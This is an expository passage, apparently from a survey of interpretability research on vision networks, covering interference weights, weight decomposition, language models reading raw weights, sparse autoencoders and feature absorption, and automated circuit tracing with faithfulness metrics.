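The total is correct only for the last row, which is probably the rarest case. The weights show what would happen in each case, and two neurons have few enough cases to work through easily. But a layer of 512 neurons has far too many combinations to list, and the weights don't show which of them occur in real photographs.

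### Weights without a function

When a layer stores more features than it has neurons, the features overlap, and the overlap also creates weights that serve no purpose. Suppose a layer of two neurons stores "fur" along (1, 0) and "wheel" along (0.6, 0.8). A dog-head neuron in the next layer should respond to fur, so it has weights of (1, 0) and a bias of −0.6. The weight from a feature to this neuron is the dot product of the feature's direction and the neuron's weights, which is 1 for fur and 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6 for wheel. The weight of 0.6 makes wheels look like evidence for a dog's head.

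| In the picture | Activations | Sum with bias | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | (1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Wheel | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0 |
| Fur and wheel | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A wheel alone has no effect because the bias cancels it. But when fur and a wheel appear together, the weight of 0.6 raises the response from 0.4 to 1.0. If that combination is rare in the training data, the error adds little to the average loss, so training does little to correct it.

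Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these interference weights. They describe their results as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in their claims. In their first model, 100 features share 20 neurons. To separate useful weights from interference, they removed the weight between each pair of features and measured the loss. Removing a useful weight raises the loss, while removing an interference weight leaves it about the same or lowers it.

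Ignoring small weights does not always remove interference. In a second model, with 128 features in 16 neurons, interference weights overlapped in size with the other weights, so no cutoff could separate them. Testing every weight separately is also impractical in a large network, because two layers with a million features each would have a trillion weights between them.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes such weights in a network trained on real text. The model has a single layer and 2.9 million weights, which become about 331 million when written out between every pair of features, word fragments and positions. The largest direct weight from the fragment "IN" favours "utions" as the next fragment. That sequence never occurs in the training text, so the weight can only make the predictions worse.

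Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so the team ranked the weights by how much they changed the model's predictions on about 537 million fragments of text. Removing the 70 per cent with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01. Large weights could also be misleading because their effects cancelled out. One feature responded to line breaks, but its largest positive weights came from positions in the text. A second path through the network carried nearly the opposite signal from the same positions, so the two paths together acted almost like a constant.

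Removing interference did not make even this tiny model easy to read. In a random sample, nearly half of the written-out weights lowered the loss on average, which suggests that tens of millions of them are useful. Turner and colleagues think that choosing better features could reduce that number.

### A test on vision transformers

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, tested raw weights on image networks. They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates part of a vision transformer's calculations. It uses many features, or concepts, but only a few are active at a time. The weights they studied belong to the transcoder, so they only approximate the transformer's own.

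The raw weight between two concepts measures how well the direction that the earlier one writes to matches the direction that the later one reads from. To reduce interference, the team multiplied it by how often the two are active together:

corrected weight = share of cases with both active × raw weight

In the example above, the raw weights are 1 for fur and 0.6 for the wheel. If the dog-head neuron is active together with fur in 10 per cent of cases and with the wheel in 0.1 per cent, the corrected weights are 0.1 and 0.0006. The weight for fur is now about 167 times the weight for the wheel, up from about 1.7 times.

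For each of 50 ImageNet labels, researchers took the ten earlier concepts with the highest weights, replaced their activations with the mean, and measured how often the network still gave the right label. They tested CLIP, DINO (which learns from pictures without labels) and a vision transformer trained with labels.

| Concepts removed | CLIP | DINO | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
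| Ten at random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Highest raw weights | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Most often active together | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Highest corrected weights | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

Raw weights are somewhat informative, since removing the concepts they ranked highest cut CLIP's accuracy by 12 points, but removing those ranked highest by the corrected weights cut it by 38. Ranking concepts only by how often they were active together did no better than raw weights, so the improvement came from combining this frequency with the weights.

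Removing random concepts unexpectedly raised CLIP's accuracy by 6 points, which suggests that small differences in this table may not mean much. The 5-point gap between raw and corrected weights for DINO is therefore less convincing than the gaps of 26 points for CLIP and 16 for the transformer trained with labels.

The correction requires running the network on pictures. Chen, Li and Peng also used pictures of each label to choose the late concepts they traced back from. So their best method combines weights with observation, much as the earlier work on InceptionV1 did.

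### Splitting the weights into parts

Other researchers have looked for simpler parts within the weights themselves. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, came closest to reading an image network without pictures. They studied CLIP's attention heads, which copy information between patches of the picture. One matrix of weights determines what each head copies. Singular value decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, splits its effect on an input x into simple steps:

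output = σ₁(x · u₁)v₁ + σ₂(x · u₂)v₂ + …

Each step measures how far x points along a direction u, multiplies the result by a strength σ, and writes it along another direction v. Because CLIP represents pictures and text in one shared space, the team could describe each v as a mixture of words and phrases. One mixture included "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", and another included "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter".

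This method uses no pictures, but it needs names from CLIP's text network, and InceptionV1 has no text network. The method also allows at most 64 directions per head, all at right angles, so it can't give each of several hundred overlapping features its own direction. It shows what a head could write, but the head's actual output depends on the picture. Still, the team changed CLIP's behaviour by strengthening or weakening single directions, for example making it less sensitive to misleading associations, so at least some directions affect its answers.

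A deeper problem is that the same matrix can be split in many ways:

```
2  1     2  1     0  0     1.5  1.5      0.5  -0.5
1  2  =  0  0  +  1  2  =  1.5  1.5  +  -0.5   0.5
```

The first split has one part for each of the two later neurons. The second, the singular value decomposition, has one part that responds to the sum of the two inputs and another that responds to their difference. If the two inputs are always equal, the difference is always zero, and the part that responds to the sum describes everything the network does. If only one input is ever active at a time, splitting the matrix by columns is simplest. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) makes the same general point that weights alone do not show which of the possible parts a network uses.

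Parameter decomposition therefore uses data to choose the split. The recent versions work roughly like this:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of parts, each with one direction to read from and one to write to. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so their directions can overlap.
2. Train a helper network to predict which parts each input needs.
3. Weaken or remove the other parts and check that the output stays the same.
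4. Adjust the parts so that they add up to the original weights and each input needs as few as possible.

In the earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), each part was as large as the whole network, so the method took a lot of computation. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced SPD, which removes random combinations of smaller parts. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), SPD also replaced APD's fixed number of active parts with a learned estimate of which parts matter. Other researchers later applied SPD to one layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model.

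Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split 24 weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million weights into parts. Their method, VPD, searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage, which makes the test harder to pass by accident. For instance, if two parts cancel each other, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone does.

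The split left about 10,000 parts in use, and an average of 205 of them mattered at any one position in a text. The model's loss rose only from 2.71 to 2.72 when all the parts were kept. It rose to between 2.94 and 3.02 when only those that mattered were kept, a level the original model had reached after about a tenth of its training. After 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, the output had changed moderately, but after 160 steps it bore almost no relation to the original. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search would not necessarily be desirable.

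Cao and colleagues worked with Qwen-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, but split only one of its matrices into parts. They tied each part to a feature in the model's activations. In a similar test on Gemma-2-2B, a language model had to pick which of five pieces of text didn't belong with a part. It was right 62 per cent of the time with their parts and 20 per cent with VPD's, which is no better than guessing.

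Both teams found the parts by running their models on large amounts of text, so neither method works from the weights alone. They also studied language models, and it's unclear how well their methods would work on a convolutional classifier.

### Language models as readers

In 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a large language model, could tell what a small network was for from its raw weights. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, using four networks that play simple video games. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game in all 12 attempts, but did no better than chance when the team shuffled the weights within each matrix. On three new games, Astra identified where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked. The team concluded that Astra was mainly reading the first layer,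 where each weight belongs to a known square of the board.

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small convolutional image classifiers as text, about 125,000 numbers for each network, and no tools. Given a network trained on CIFAR-10, the model correctly identified the dataset. It also found that the last layer's weights split the outputs into two groups, which were in fact vehicles and animals.

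Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles became outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude found the two groups in their new positions but named the classes according to CIFAR-10's usual order, and it misidentified all nine pairs of classes it interpreted. For example, it mistook automobile and truck for deer and horse. In a session with the usual order, it had acknowledged this limit, saying, "The weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which." It added that it relied on the usual order to tell the cat from the dog.

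Two other networks had learned to tell cats from dogs. Claude guessed the task correctly for one, with 35 per cent confidence, and wrongly for the other. In one of these sessions, after looking at only 10 of 78 neurons, it reported that evidence was strongest at the top of the picture and took this as a sign of heads and ears. When Ahmed included all 78, the evidence peaked in the second of four rows. A third kind of network classified satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy, but Claude described it as a classifier of animal photographs and interpreted its output for trees as "frog".

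Ahmed ran most of these tests only once. It may also be impossible for any reader to follow 125,000 weights through a network without a calculator. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a study in which Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse with 3,457, which is far fewer than the about 7 million weights in InceptionV1.

Tools remove much of the problem with arithmetic. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) let Astra write programs and run each network up to 50 times. The tasks included finding a network's maximum output, repairing damaged weights and making a 20-breed classifier label photographs of one breed as another. Astra passed all 448 tests in which the weights alone determined the answer. It passed 514 of the 742 tests (69 per cent) in which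 the answer depended on how a network behaved on real data that Astra had not seen, such as photographs of pets. A newer version, Astra 6.2, did much better on a selection of the hardest tasks, so this limitation is shrinking quickly.

Weights can be easy to read if their author wanted a simple program. Astra wrote a network that plays the game Breakout using only 815 of its 20,486 possible weights. Two language models independently translated it back into ordinary code without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that Goworek and colleagues tested. Ordinary training, by contrast, gives nearly every weight a nonzero value. Handwritten digits are hard to recognise with explicit rules, and Astra's attempts at writing a network for that task averaged only 50 per cent accuracy, compared with 97 per cent for a trained network.

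### Do separately trained networks agree?

If the order of neurons is arbitrary, two networks could have learned the same thing even though their weights look completely different. To check, researchers first have to match the neurons. In 2015, Yixuan Li and colleagues trained several networks with AlexNet's design from different random starting weights and paired neurons that responded similarly to the same pictures. Some neurons had a clear counterpart in every network, while others had none. Sometimes a group of neurons in one network carried about the same information as a group in another, even though the individual neurons did not match.

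Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues tested the match more directly in the 2022 paper *Git Re-Basin*. They reordered the neurons of one network to fit another, then averaged the two networks' weights. Averaging without reordering usually produces a poor classifier because it combines unrelated weights. After reordering, they could average two very wide ResNets, trained separately on CIFAR-10, with almost no loss of performance. The method worked less well for narrower networks.

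One of their matching methods compares only weights, without any pictures. If researchers had named the neurons of one network, they could in principle use this method to carry the names over to another. This would help only with neurons that have a counterpart. If one network stores a dog feature in a single neuron and another spreads it over several, researchers would need a different method.

Comparing networks might also help identify interference. When Olah, Turner and Conerly trained their first toy model twice from different random starts, the useful weights were positive both times, but the interference weights were unrelated between the two. With longer training, the useful weights matched perfectly, while the interference weights still did not. Someone reading the weights could therefore keep those that two networks share and ignore the rest.

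But this filter fails if the training data lead both networks to overlap the same features. Stevinson and colleagues saw such consistent overlaps among the labels of CIFAR-10. If every network stores cars in its dog neurons, the interference between cars and dogs will appear in every network. In the toy model, the researchers also knew all the features in advance. In a real classifier, they would first have to separate the features in both networks before comparing the weights between those features.

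## Separating mixed neurons with sparse autoencoders

If a network also uses its dog neurons to represent cars, studying those neurons one at a time cannot separate the two. Sparse autoencoders offer a way to find the separate features by rewriting a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers call each direction on the list a latent and hope that it matches one feature of the original network, but the training procedure does not guarantee this.

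### How the method works

Let x be a layer's activations at one position in a picture. A common version of the method has three steps:

1. Encode: for every latent, compute a weighted sum of the activations and add a bias.
2. Select: keep the k largest of these readings and set all the others to zero.
3. Decode: multiply each remaining reading by its latent's direction, and add up the results.

As formulas, these are

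z = TopK( E(x − c) + b )

x′ = Dz + c

Here E contains the encoder's weights, the columns of D are the latents' directions, and b and c are biases. Training adjusts all four to make the reconstruction x′ as close as possible to x. The loss is the squared error ‖x − x′‖², so the autoencoder learns without any labels. An older version uses ReLU instead of TopK and discourages large readings with a penalty:

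loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ · (z₁ + z₂ + …)

A larger λ leaves fewer latents active.

In the earlier example of three dog neurons, a dog activates one of them at 2, and a car activates all three at 1. Four directions of length 1 can separate these features: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) for the dogs, and (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) for the car. The following results assume that the encoder uses the same directions, the biases are zero, and k is 1.

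| In the picture | Activations | Readings for three dogs and car | Latent kept | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of dog | (2, 0, 0) | 2, 0, 0, 1.15 | First dog | (2, 0, 0) |
| Car | (1, 1, 1) | 1, 1, 1, 1.73 | Car | (1, 1, 1) |

Each latent stands for one thing, even though all three neurons are mixed. If the dog and the car appear together and k is 2, this encoder keeps the right two latents, but both readings are too high (3 and 2.89 instead of 2 and 1.73). Training can adjust the encoder's weights to reduce such errors.

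### Giving a latent a name

Researchers name latents much as they name neurons, by looking at the pictures that activate them. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, built a tool that lets a user mark patches of a picture, such as those showing a bird's wing. The tool adds up each latent's readings over those patches, picks the latents with the highest totals, and shows other photographs that strongly activate each one. If a latent's photographs all show blue feathers, "blue feathers" is a plausible name for it.

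Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) automated the naming of latents and scored the results in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They divided each picture into a 4 by 4 grid, and one AI model described every square in words. A language model was given the descriptions and the latent's activation in each square for five pictures that activate the latent strongly, and it proposed a name. It then predicted the latent's activation in each square of ten other pictures, using only the name and the descriptions of those pictures. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

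The team tested 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision network and picture collection. The reconstructions accounted for 89 to 99 per cent of the variation in the activations, but the average naming scores were only 0.02 to 0.43. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that the latents have clear meanings. Scores may also be low because the descriptions leave out much of what a picture shows. Chiaburu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between the scores and those of human volunteers, but they used only 14 pictures and two latents ("branches" and "water"), and the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

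### The missing curve detectors

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied the method to the network that Olah's group had studied by hand. The first autoencoders covered five early layers, up to mixed3b. Gorton took activations from ten positions in each ImageNet picture, favouring positions with strong activations because most positions show background and activate the neurons only weakly. Gorton trained each autoencoder on 5 billion sets of activations. The one for mixed3b covered only the module's 96 neurons with 5×5 filters and had eight latents per neuron, 768 in all.

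The curve neurons in mixed3b don't respond to curves at certain angles. Gorton tested the autoencoder's latents on artificial drawings of curves. Some latents matched the known neurons, and others responded at the missing angles. So the network does represent those angles, but it spreads them over several neurons, which is why a neuron-by-neuron search could not find them.

Several mixed neurons also separated into simpler parts. Neuron 3b:376 responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. The autoencoder replaced it with one latent for boundaries in general and another for the edge of fur. Neuron 3b:359, which responds to curves at two very different angles, separated into a latent for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. The third latent's highest activation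 fell as the penalty increased, while those of the two single-curve latents rose.

To check the meaning of a latent, Gorton looked at photographs from ten equal intervals between zero and its highest activation. This guards against choosing a name that fits only the photographs that activate the latent most strongly. But the paper presents selected examples and does not measure what share of the latents have a clear meaning.

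Training on one group of neurons at a time also hid some features. When Gorton trained an autoencoder on all of mixed3b, even the latent most concentrated on the 5×5 neurons had only about 80 per cent of its positive weight there. In a preliminary test on mixed5b, the last module, most latents were spread even more widely. Bozoukov (2025) reports in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* that Gorton also found interpretable features among mixed5b's mixed neurons.

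### Animals in the middle layers

Bozoukov studied the five middle modules, mixed4a to mixed4e, using autoencoders that kept the 32 largest readings and had 16 latents per neuron. The autoencoder for mixed4b therefore had 8,192 latents. Each autoencoder was trained on about a billion sets of activations. Bozoukov chose the TopK version partly because it leaves fewer latents permanently inactive. One very large autoencoder of the older type, trained on a language model, used only 12 million of its 34 million latents.

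In mixed4b, the latents that relied most on the 5×5 neurons often responded to animals facing left or right, or to animals on one side of the picture. Neuron 4b:409 is probably one of the 5×5 neurons, and Olah's group had traced its separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads through the same layer. The sparse autoencoder found a similar distinction without using the group's names for the neurons.

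Later modules had latents for dogs' legs, fluffy white dog fur and particular breeds. In mixed4d, the latents for animal parts typically had 40 to 60 per cent of their weight on the 5×5 neurons, which make up 12 per cent of the module.

These are again selected examples, and Bozoukov does not say whether any latent recovered the car feature that Olah and colleagues found in mixed4d's dog neurons. The most direct test of whether the method can separate the car and dog features would have been to find such a latent and show that it is active on cars but not on dogs.

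### Are learned directions easier to understand?

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, compared neurons with learned directions in three experiments with a total of 560 participants. For each of 80 neurons from ResNet-50, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most. They split the layer's activations for those photographs into ten directions using non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method that, like a sparse autoencoder, rewrites activations as sums of learned directions. They used the direction that was most often the strongest.

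The task came from Zimmermann and colleagues' study of neurons. Participants saw one group of photographs that strongly activated a neuron or direction and another group that barely activated it. They then chose which of two new photographs belonged with the first group.

| Pictures shown | Neurons (% correct) | Learned directions (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 78.8 | 83.5 |
| Photographs, with similar kinds of object in both groups | 76.2 | 85.1 |
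| Photographs and synthetic pictures | 74.1 | 80.0 |

The second experiment addresses a weakness in the first. If one group shows fish and the other shows dogs, a participant can match a new fish photograph to the first group without knowing whether the neuron responds to scales, fins or water. The researchers therefore looked for photographs with the same or related labels that barely activated the neuron or direction. They could not always find close matches, but the learned directions kept their advantage, which was larger in deeper layers.

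Removing a learned direction generally lowered a picture's logit more than removing a neuron did, except in the earliest of the four groups of layers. A direction combines several neurons, so removing it can take away more activity, and the larger drop does not necessarily mean that the directions are closer to what the network uses.

Colin and colleagues caution that their task measures how much a set of pictures has in common, which is only a rough stand-in for understanding. The task also used pictures near the extremes, and in the earlier tests on neurons, people did much worse with less extreme pictures. The results also don't show that a large sparse autoencoder would do equally well, because the team fitted ten directions to each neuron's own pictures.

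### Changing a latent to test its name

If a latent really stands for blue feathers, reducing it should make a bird look less blue to the network. Stevens and colleagues tested this on a CLIP vision transformer, using an autoencoder with 24,576 latents. They could not simply replace the activations with the reconstruction, because its errors might change the answer by themselves. So they proceeded as follows:

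1. Reconstruct the activations and store the error, e = x − x′.
2. Change the reading of one latent.
3. Decode the changed readings and add e back.
4. Pass the result through the rest of the network and compare the answers.

If nobody changes a latent, the third step gives back exactly the original activations, so any difference in the answer must come from the edit.

On a photograph of a blue jay, reducing the "blue feathers" latent changed the answer to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. In another test, the team used DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, to identify what was in each part of a beach scene. Suppressing a "sand" latent across the whole picture changed the labels of the sandy areas to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the other labels almost unchanged.

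These edits are stronger evidence than matching photographs, because they show that the latent's direction affects the answer in the expected way. However, the team chose the examples by hand and reported no success rate. The edits also cannot show that a latent is one of the network's own features, because two directions that each partly encode blue could produce the same change even if the network stored the colour along neither.

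### Looking for a latent above the breeds

ImageNet has no "dog" label, but an autoencoder trained without labels could still learn a latent for dogs in general. In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that match broader groups in WordNet's hierarchy. They trained a separate autoencoder with 12,288 latents on each of DINOv2's 40 layers. The input was the class token, a list of numbers that summarises the whole picture.

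For each latent, they recorded the ImageNet labels that activated it and found the smallest WordNet group containing all of them. The latent's coverage is

coverage = labels that activate the latent / all ImageNet labels in that group

One latent in layer 24 responded to 7 of ImageNet's 59 kinds of bird, a coverage of 0.119. Most latents in that layer responded either to a single label or to many unrelated ones. Layer 36 had 90 latents that responded to more than one label and had a coverage of exactly 1, meaning that each responded to every label in its group. These groups included whales, sharks and rays, woodwind instruments and warships.

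Olson and colleagues do not report a latent for dogs or say whether one was among the 90. A coverage of 1 is much harder to reach for dogs than for whales, so even a useful dog latent could fall short of it. The whale latent only has to respond to two labels, grey whale and killer whale, while a dog latent would have to respond to all 118 breeds. If it missed only beagles, its coverage would be 117/118, or 0.99, and it would not be among the 90. If it responded to every breed and also to red foxes, the smallest group would be "canine", which has 130 labels, and its coverage would be 119/130, or 0.92.

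### How a dog latent can ignore beagles

An autoencoder can also miss a general dog feature that the network has. Suppose the network represents "dog" along (1, 0) and the additional features of a beagle along (0, 1). A husky then gives activations of (1, 0), and a beagle gives (1, 1). In this example, the husky has no latent of its own. The table shows two ways to encode these activations.

| | Separate latents | "Dog" folded into "beagle" |
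|---|---|---|
| Direction of the dog latent | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direction of the beagle latent | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Reading of the dog latent | x₁ | max(0, x₁ − x₂) |
| Reading of the beagle latent | x₂ | x₂ |
| Active on a husky | Dog | Dog |
| Active on a beagle | Dog and beagle | Beagle only |
| Sum of readings on a beagle | 2 | 1 |

Both versions reconstruct the husky and the beagle perfectly, but the second has a smaller penalty on beagles, so training tends to push the autoencoder toward it. The dog latent then responds to dogs other than beagles. Researchers call this absorption, because the narrower latent has absorbed the broader one.

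The survey by Shi and colleagues gives the general calculation, which comes from David Chanin and colleagues. If the beagle latent takes over a share δ of the dog feature, the penalty on a beagle is 2 − δ. This penalty falls steadily as δ rises from 0 to 1, so training can reach full absorption through small steps that each lower the loss. In autoencoders that fix the length of every direction at 1, full absorption would require the beagle latent's reading to be √2, or about 1.41, which is still a smaller penalty than 2. The TopK version has no penalty, but absorption would free one of its k places for another latent.

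If all 118 breeds had their own latents and each absorbed "dog", the dog latent would never be active. A researcher who looked only at the list of latents would conclude that the network has no general concept of a dog, even though a simple probe could read one from the same layer. Failing to find a dog latent is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks a dog feature. Superposition does not cause this absorption, since the two directions in the example are at right angles.

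The measured cases of absorption come from a language model, Gemma-2-2B. Chanin's team found a latent that responds to words beginning with S but not to "short", which activated its own latent instead. When they removed that latent, the model's score for the correct first letter fell by more than 6 relative to the other letters, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Across many autoencoders, the average rate of absorption reached about 35 per cent, and it increased with longer lists and fewer active latents. These figures depend on thresholds that the team set by hand and on a single spelling task, so they do not show how common absorption is in image networks.

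Researchers could run a similar test for dogs by fitting a probe for "dog" and looking for breeds on which the probe gives a high reading but the dog latent is inactive. They could then remove the active breed latents and see whether the combined probability of all 118 breeds falls. If only that one breed's probability fell and the probabilities of other breeds rose to make up for it, absorption would be a poor explanation.

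One proposed remedy, Matryoshka training, requires the first latents in the list to reconstruct the activations without the rest. A general dog latent is more useful than a beagle latent when only a few are available, so the broader features tend to come first. But Shi and colleagues point out that this training imposes a hierarchy, so finding one afterwards does not show that the network uses it.

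### Different lists from the same network

The length of the list also affects which latents appear. A longer list may replace one dog latent with separate latents for terriers, hounds and puppies. This is called splitting, and it can reveal real detail, but it can also happen when there is none to find. Shi and colleagues describe an example in which the data had only two features, both noisy, yet a list of 1,000 randomly constructed latents achieved a lower combined error and penalty than the best list of two. If the list is too short, features that often appear together, such as fur and paws, can merge into one latent.

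Repeating the training with a different random start gives a partly different list. In one comparison of two lists of 3,072 latents each, 94 per cent of the latents on the first had a direction similar to one on the second (a cosine of at least 0.7). Another study found that the latents which reappeared carried most of the useful information. The others were mostly active on rare inputs. Their individual directions changed between runs, but together they covered much the same set of directions. A name for one of these unstable latents may therefore be of little use in the next run.

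Sparse autoencoders can also score well when training hardly changes their latents' directions. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) kept these directions close to their random starting values in some autoencoders, which scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. The fully trained autoencoders still did better on some tests, such as using a few latents to control how a model performs a particular task. These results come from language models, but they are a reason to be wary of relying on high interpretability scores for vision models too.

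People can be misled in the same way. In a study of the language model BERT that Shi and colleagues cite, annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, 82 per cent of the sets that most activated a random direction, and only 14 per cent of the sets of random sentences. So the sentences that most activate a random direction usually do have something in common, but this does not show that the network uses that direction.

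### Concepts that need several directions

All these autoencoders assume that each feature has a single direction. This assumption poorly suits properties that vary continuously, such as the angle of a curve. Suppose a layer represents the angle θ as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), and the autoencoder may use only one latent for each curve. With 12 latents spaced 30 degrees apart, a curve halfway between two of them is 15 degrees from each, so the reconstruction error is sin 15°, or 26 per cent of the radius. With 36 latents, the largest error is still about 9 per cent. Two directions used together could represent every angle exactly.

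Fel and colleagues therefore group the directions into blocks. Their method, a block-sparse featurizer, computes a short list of readings for each block and keeps the k blocks with the largest length,

length = √(z₁² + z₂² + … )

where the z's are the readings within that block. The length shows how strongly a concept is present, and the balance between the readings shows which version of it the picture contains. In a picture of a rabbit, for example, one block covers the face, and different readings within it correspond to the nose and the eyes.

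When the team applied this to InceptionV1, a single block stayed active on drawings of curves at every angle. The curve neurons, and the latents that fill the gaps between them, each respond to one part of that range. The team gave the block 16 dimensions, but three simple patterns accounted for 89 per cent of its variation as the curve turned. The pattern that repeated once per full turn accounted for 59 per cent, and those that repeated two and three times accounted for 18 and 12 per cent.

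The pattern that repeats twice is the same for a curve and for that curve turned upside down. Fel and colleagues suggest that this is why some of InceptionV1's neurons respond to both. It may also explain the latent that Gorton suspected was an error. If the latent's two curves are half a turn apart, its response to both could be part of how the network encodes angles, and a stronger penalty might have hidden it.

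The team also studied DINOv3, a newer vision transformer trained without labels. Larger blocks always improve the reconstruction, so the team compared block sizes by how many bits it takes to describe the activations to a fixed accuracy. They set the accuracy at 80 per cent of the variation, because losing the other 20 per cent had almost no effect on classification. Some of the bits record which latents are active. Choosing 30 of 3,000 separate latents takes about 239 bits, while choosing 10 of 1,000 blocks of three takes about 78, and both leave 30 readings to describe. The total was lowest for blocks with two to four dimensions. Even when the team allowed 16 dimensions, the average block used only about three.

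Some blocks tracked properties that have no ImageNet label. The team rendered twelve 3D models, including a bunny and a cow, with the sun at different heights and directions. One block's strength closely tracked how brightly the sun lit the object, whichever object it was, and another's tracked the amount of shadow.

For each ImageNet label, the team also picked the single block that best detected it. The blocks did better than single latents, but some improvement was likely because a block of three provides three values instead of one. The team reports no separate result for dogs. If the network represents the direction a dog's head faces in the same way as the angle of a curve, separate latents for left-facing and right-facing heads may be two points on one continuous range.

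It is also uncertain whether a concept with several dimensions is one feature. Other researchers found that language models represent the months of the year in a circle. Shi and colleagues cite an alternative explanation, that a network could produce much the same circle by squeezing twelve separate but correlated features into a small space. The shape of the activations alone does not show whether the network has one circular feature or twelve simple ones.

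## Tracing circuits automatically and testing them

Olah's group traced InceptionV1's circuits by hand and published no figure for how much of the network's response to dogs' heads the dog-head circuit explained. Researchers have since written programs that choose connections by their effect, and they score each circuit by how much of the network's behaviour it reproduces.

### How a program finds a circuit

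Most of the programs work backward from a target:

1. Choose the target, a single number such as the activation of one neuron or the logit for "beagle".
2. Estimate how strongly each neuron in the previous layer affects the target.
3. Keep the neurons with the largest effects.
4. Treat these neurons as the new targets and repeat, layer by layer, back to the start of the network.

Some programs use the latents of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. The most direct way to measure an effect is ablation, but it means running the network again for every neuron. Many programs use a faster estimate:

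effect ≈ g · (a − a′)

Here a is the neuron's activation, a′ is the value that would replace it, and g is the derivative of the target with respect to the activation. One backward pass through the network gives g for every neuron. The estimate can fail when removing a neuron would switch off a later one. Suppose the target is max(0, a − 2), with a = 3 and a′ = 0. The derivative is 1, so the estimated effect is 3, but the target falls by only 1, from 1 to 0.

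### Faithfulness and completeness

A circuit should reproduce the network's behaviour by itself, and it should not leave out anything that matters. Jinyeong Kim, Junhyeok Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, measure the first property, faithfulness, as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m(G) is the target's value in the whole network. To get m(C), they replace everything outside the circuit with typical activations, and to get m(∅), they replace everything. For completeness, they remove the circuit, keep the rest, and apply the same formula to what is left. They report one minus the result, so a high value means that little of the behaviour survives without the circuit.

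In this invented example, a network scores "beagle" as

score = 2 + 4 · max(ear, muzzle) + 2 · fur

All three features have the value 1 in the picture, and removing a feature sets it to 0. The score is 8 with all three features present and 2 with all three removed.

| Circuit | Score with only the circuit | Faithfulness (%) | Score without the circuit | Share lost without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
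| Ear and fur | 8 | 100 | 6 | 33 |
| Ear and muzzle | 6 | 67 | 4 | 67 |
| All three | 8 | 100 | 2 | 100 |

The circuit of ear and fur is perfectly faithful, but it omits the muzzle, which compensates when the ear is removed. Only the last column shows this omission.

Both scores also depend on the replacement values. Suppose the typical value of fur is 0.5, and the researchers use that instead of 0. The empty score rises to 3, and the circuit of ear and muzzle scores 7. The circuit's faithfulness therefore rises from 67 per cent to (7 − 3)/(8 − 3) = 80 per cent, although neither the circuit nor the network has changed.

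### Cutting a network down to one neuron

In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) looked for the smallest part of a network that still computes a chosen neuron. They worked with kernels, the small grids of weights that each connect one neuron to one neuron in the next layer. They scored each kernel by multiplying its output by the derivative of the chosen neuron's activation, then removed the lowest-scoring kernels without retraining the network. They compared the neuron's activations before and after pruning on 2,000 ImageNet pictures.

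Neuron 56 in AlexNet's third convolutional layer depends on 12,864 kernels. Hamblin and colleagues kept 13, and the neuron's activations still correlated highly with the originals. Those 13 fit into a single diagram that goes back to the pixels. The diagram shows that the neuron mainly responds to a magenta dot to the right of centre, although its synthetic picture suggests something much more complicated.

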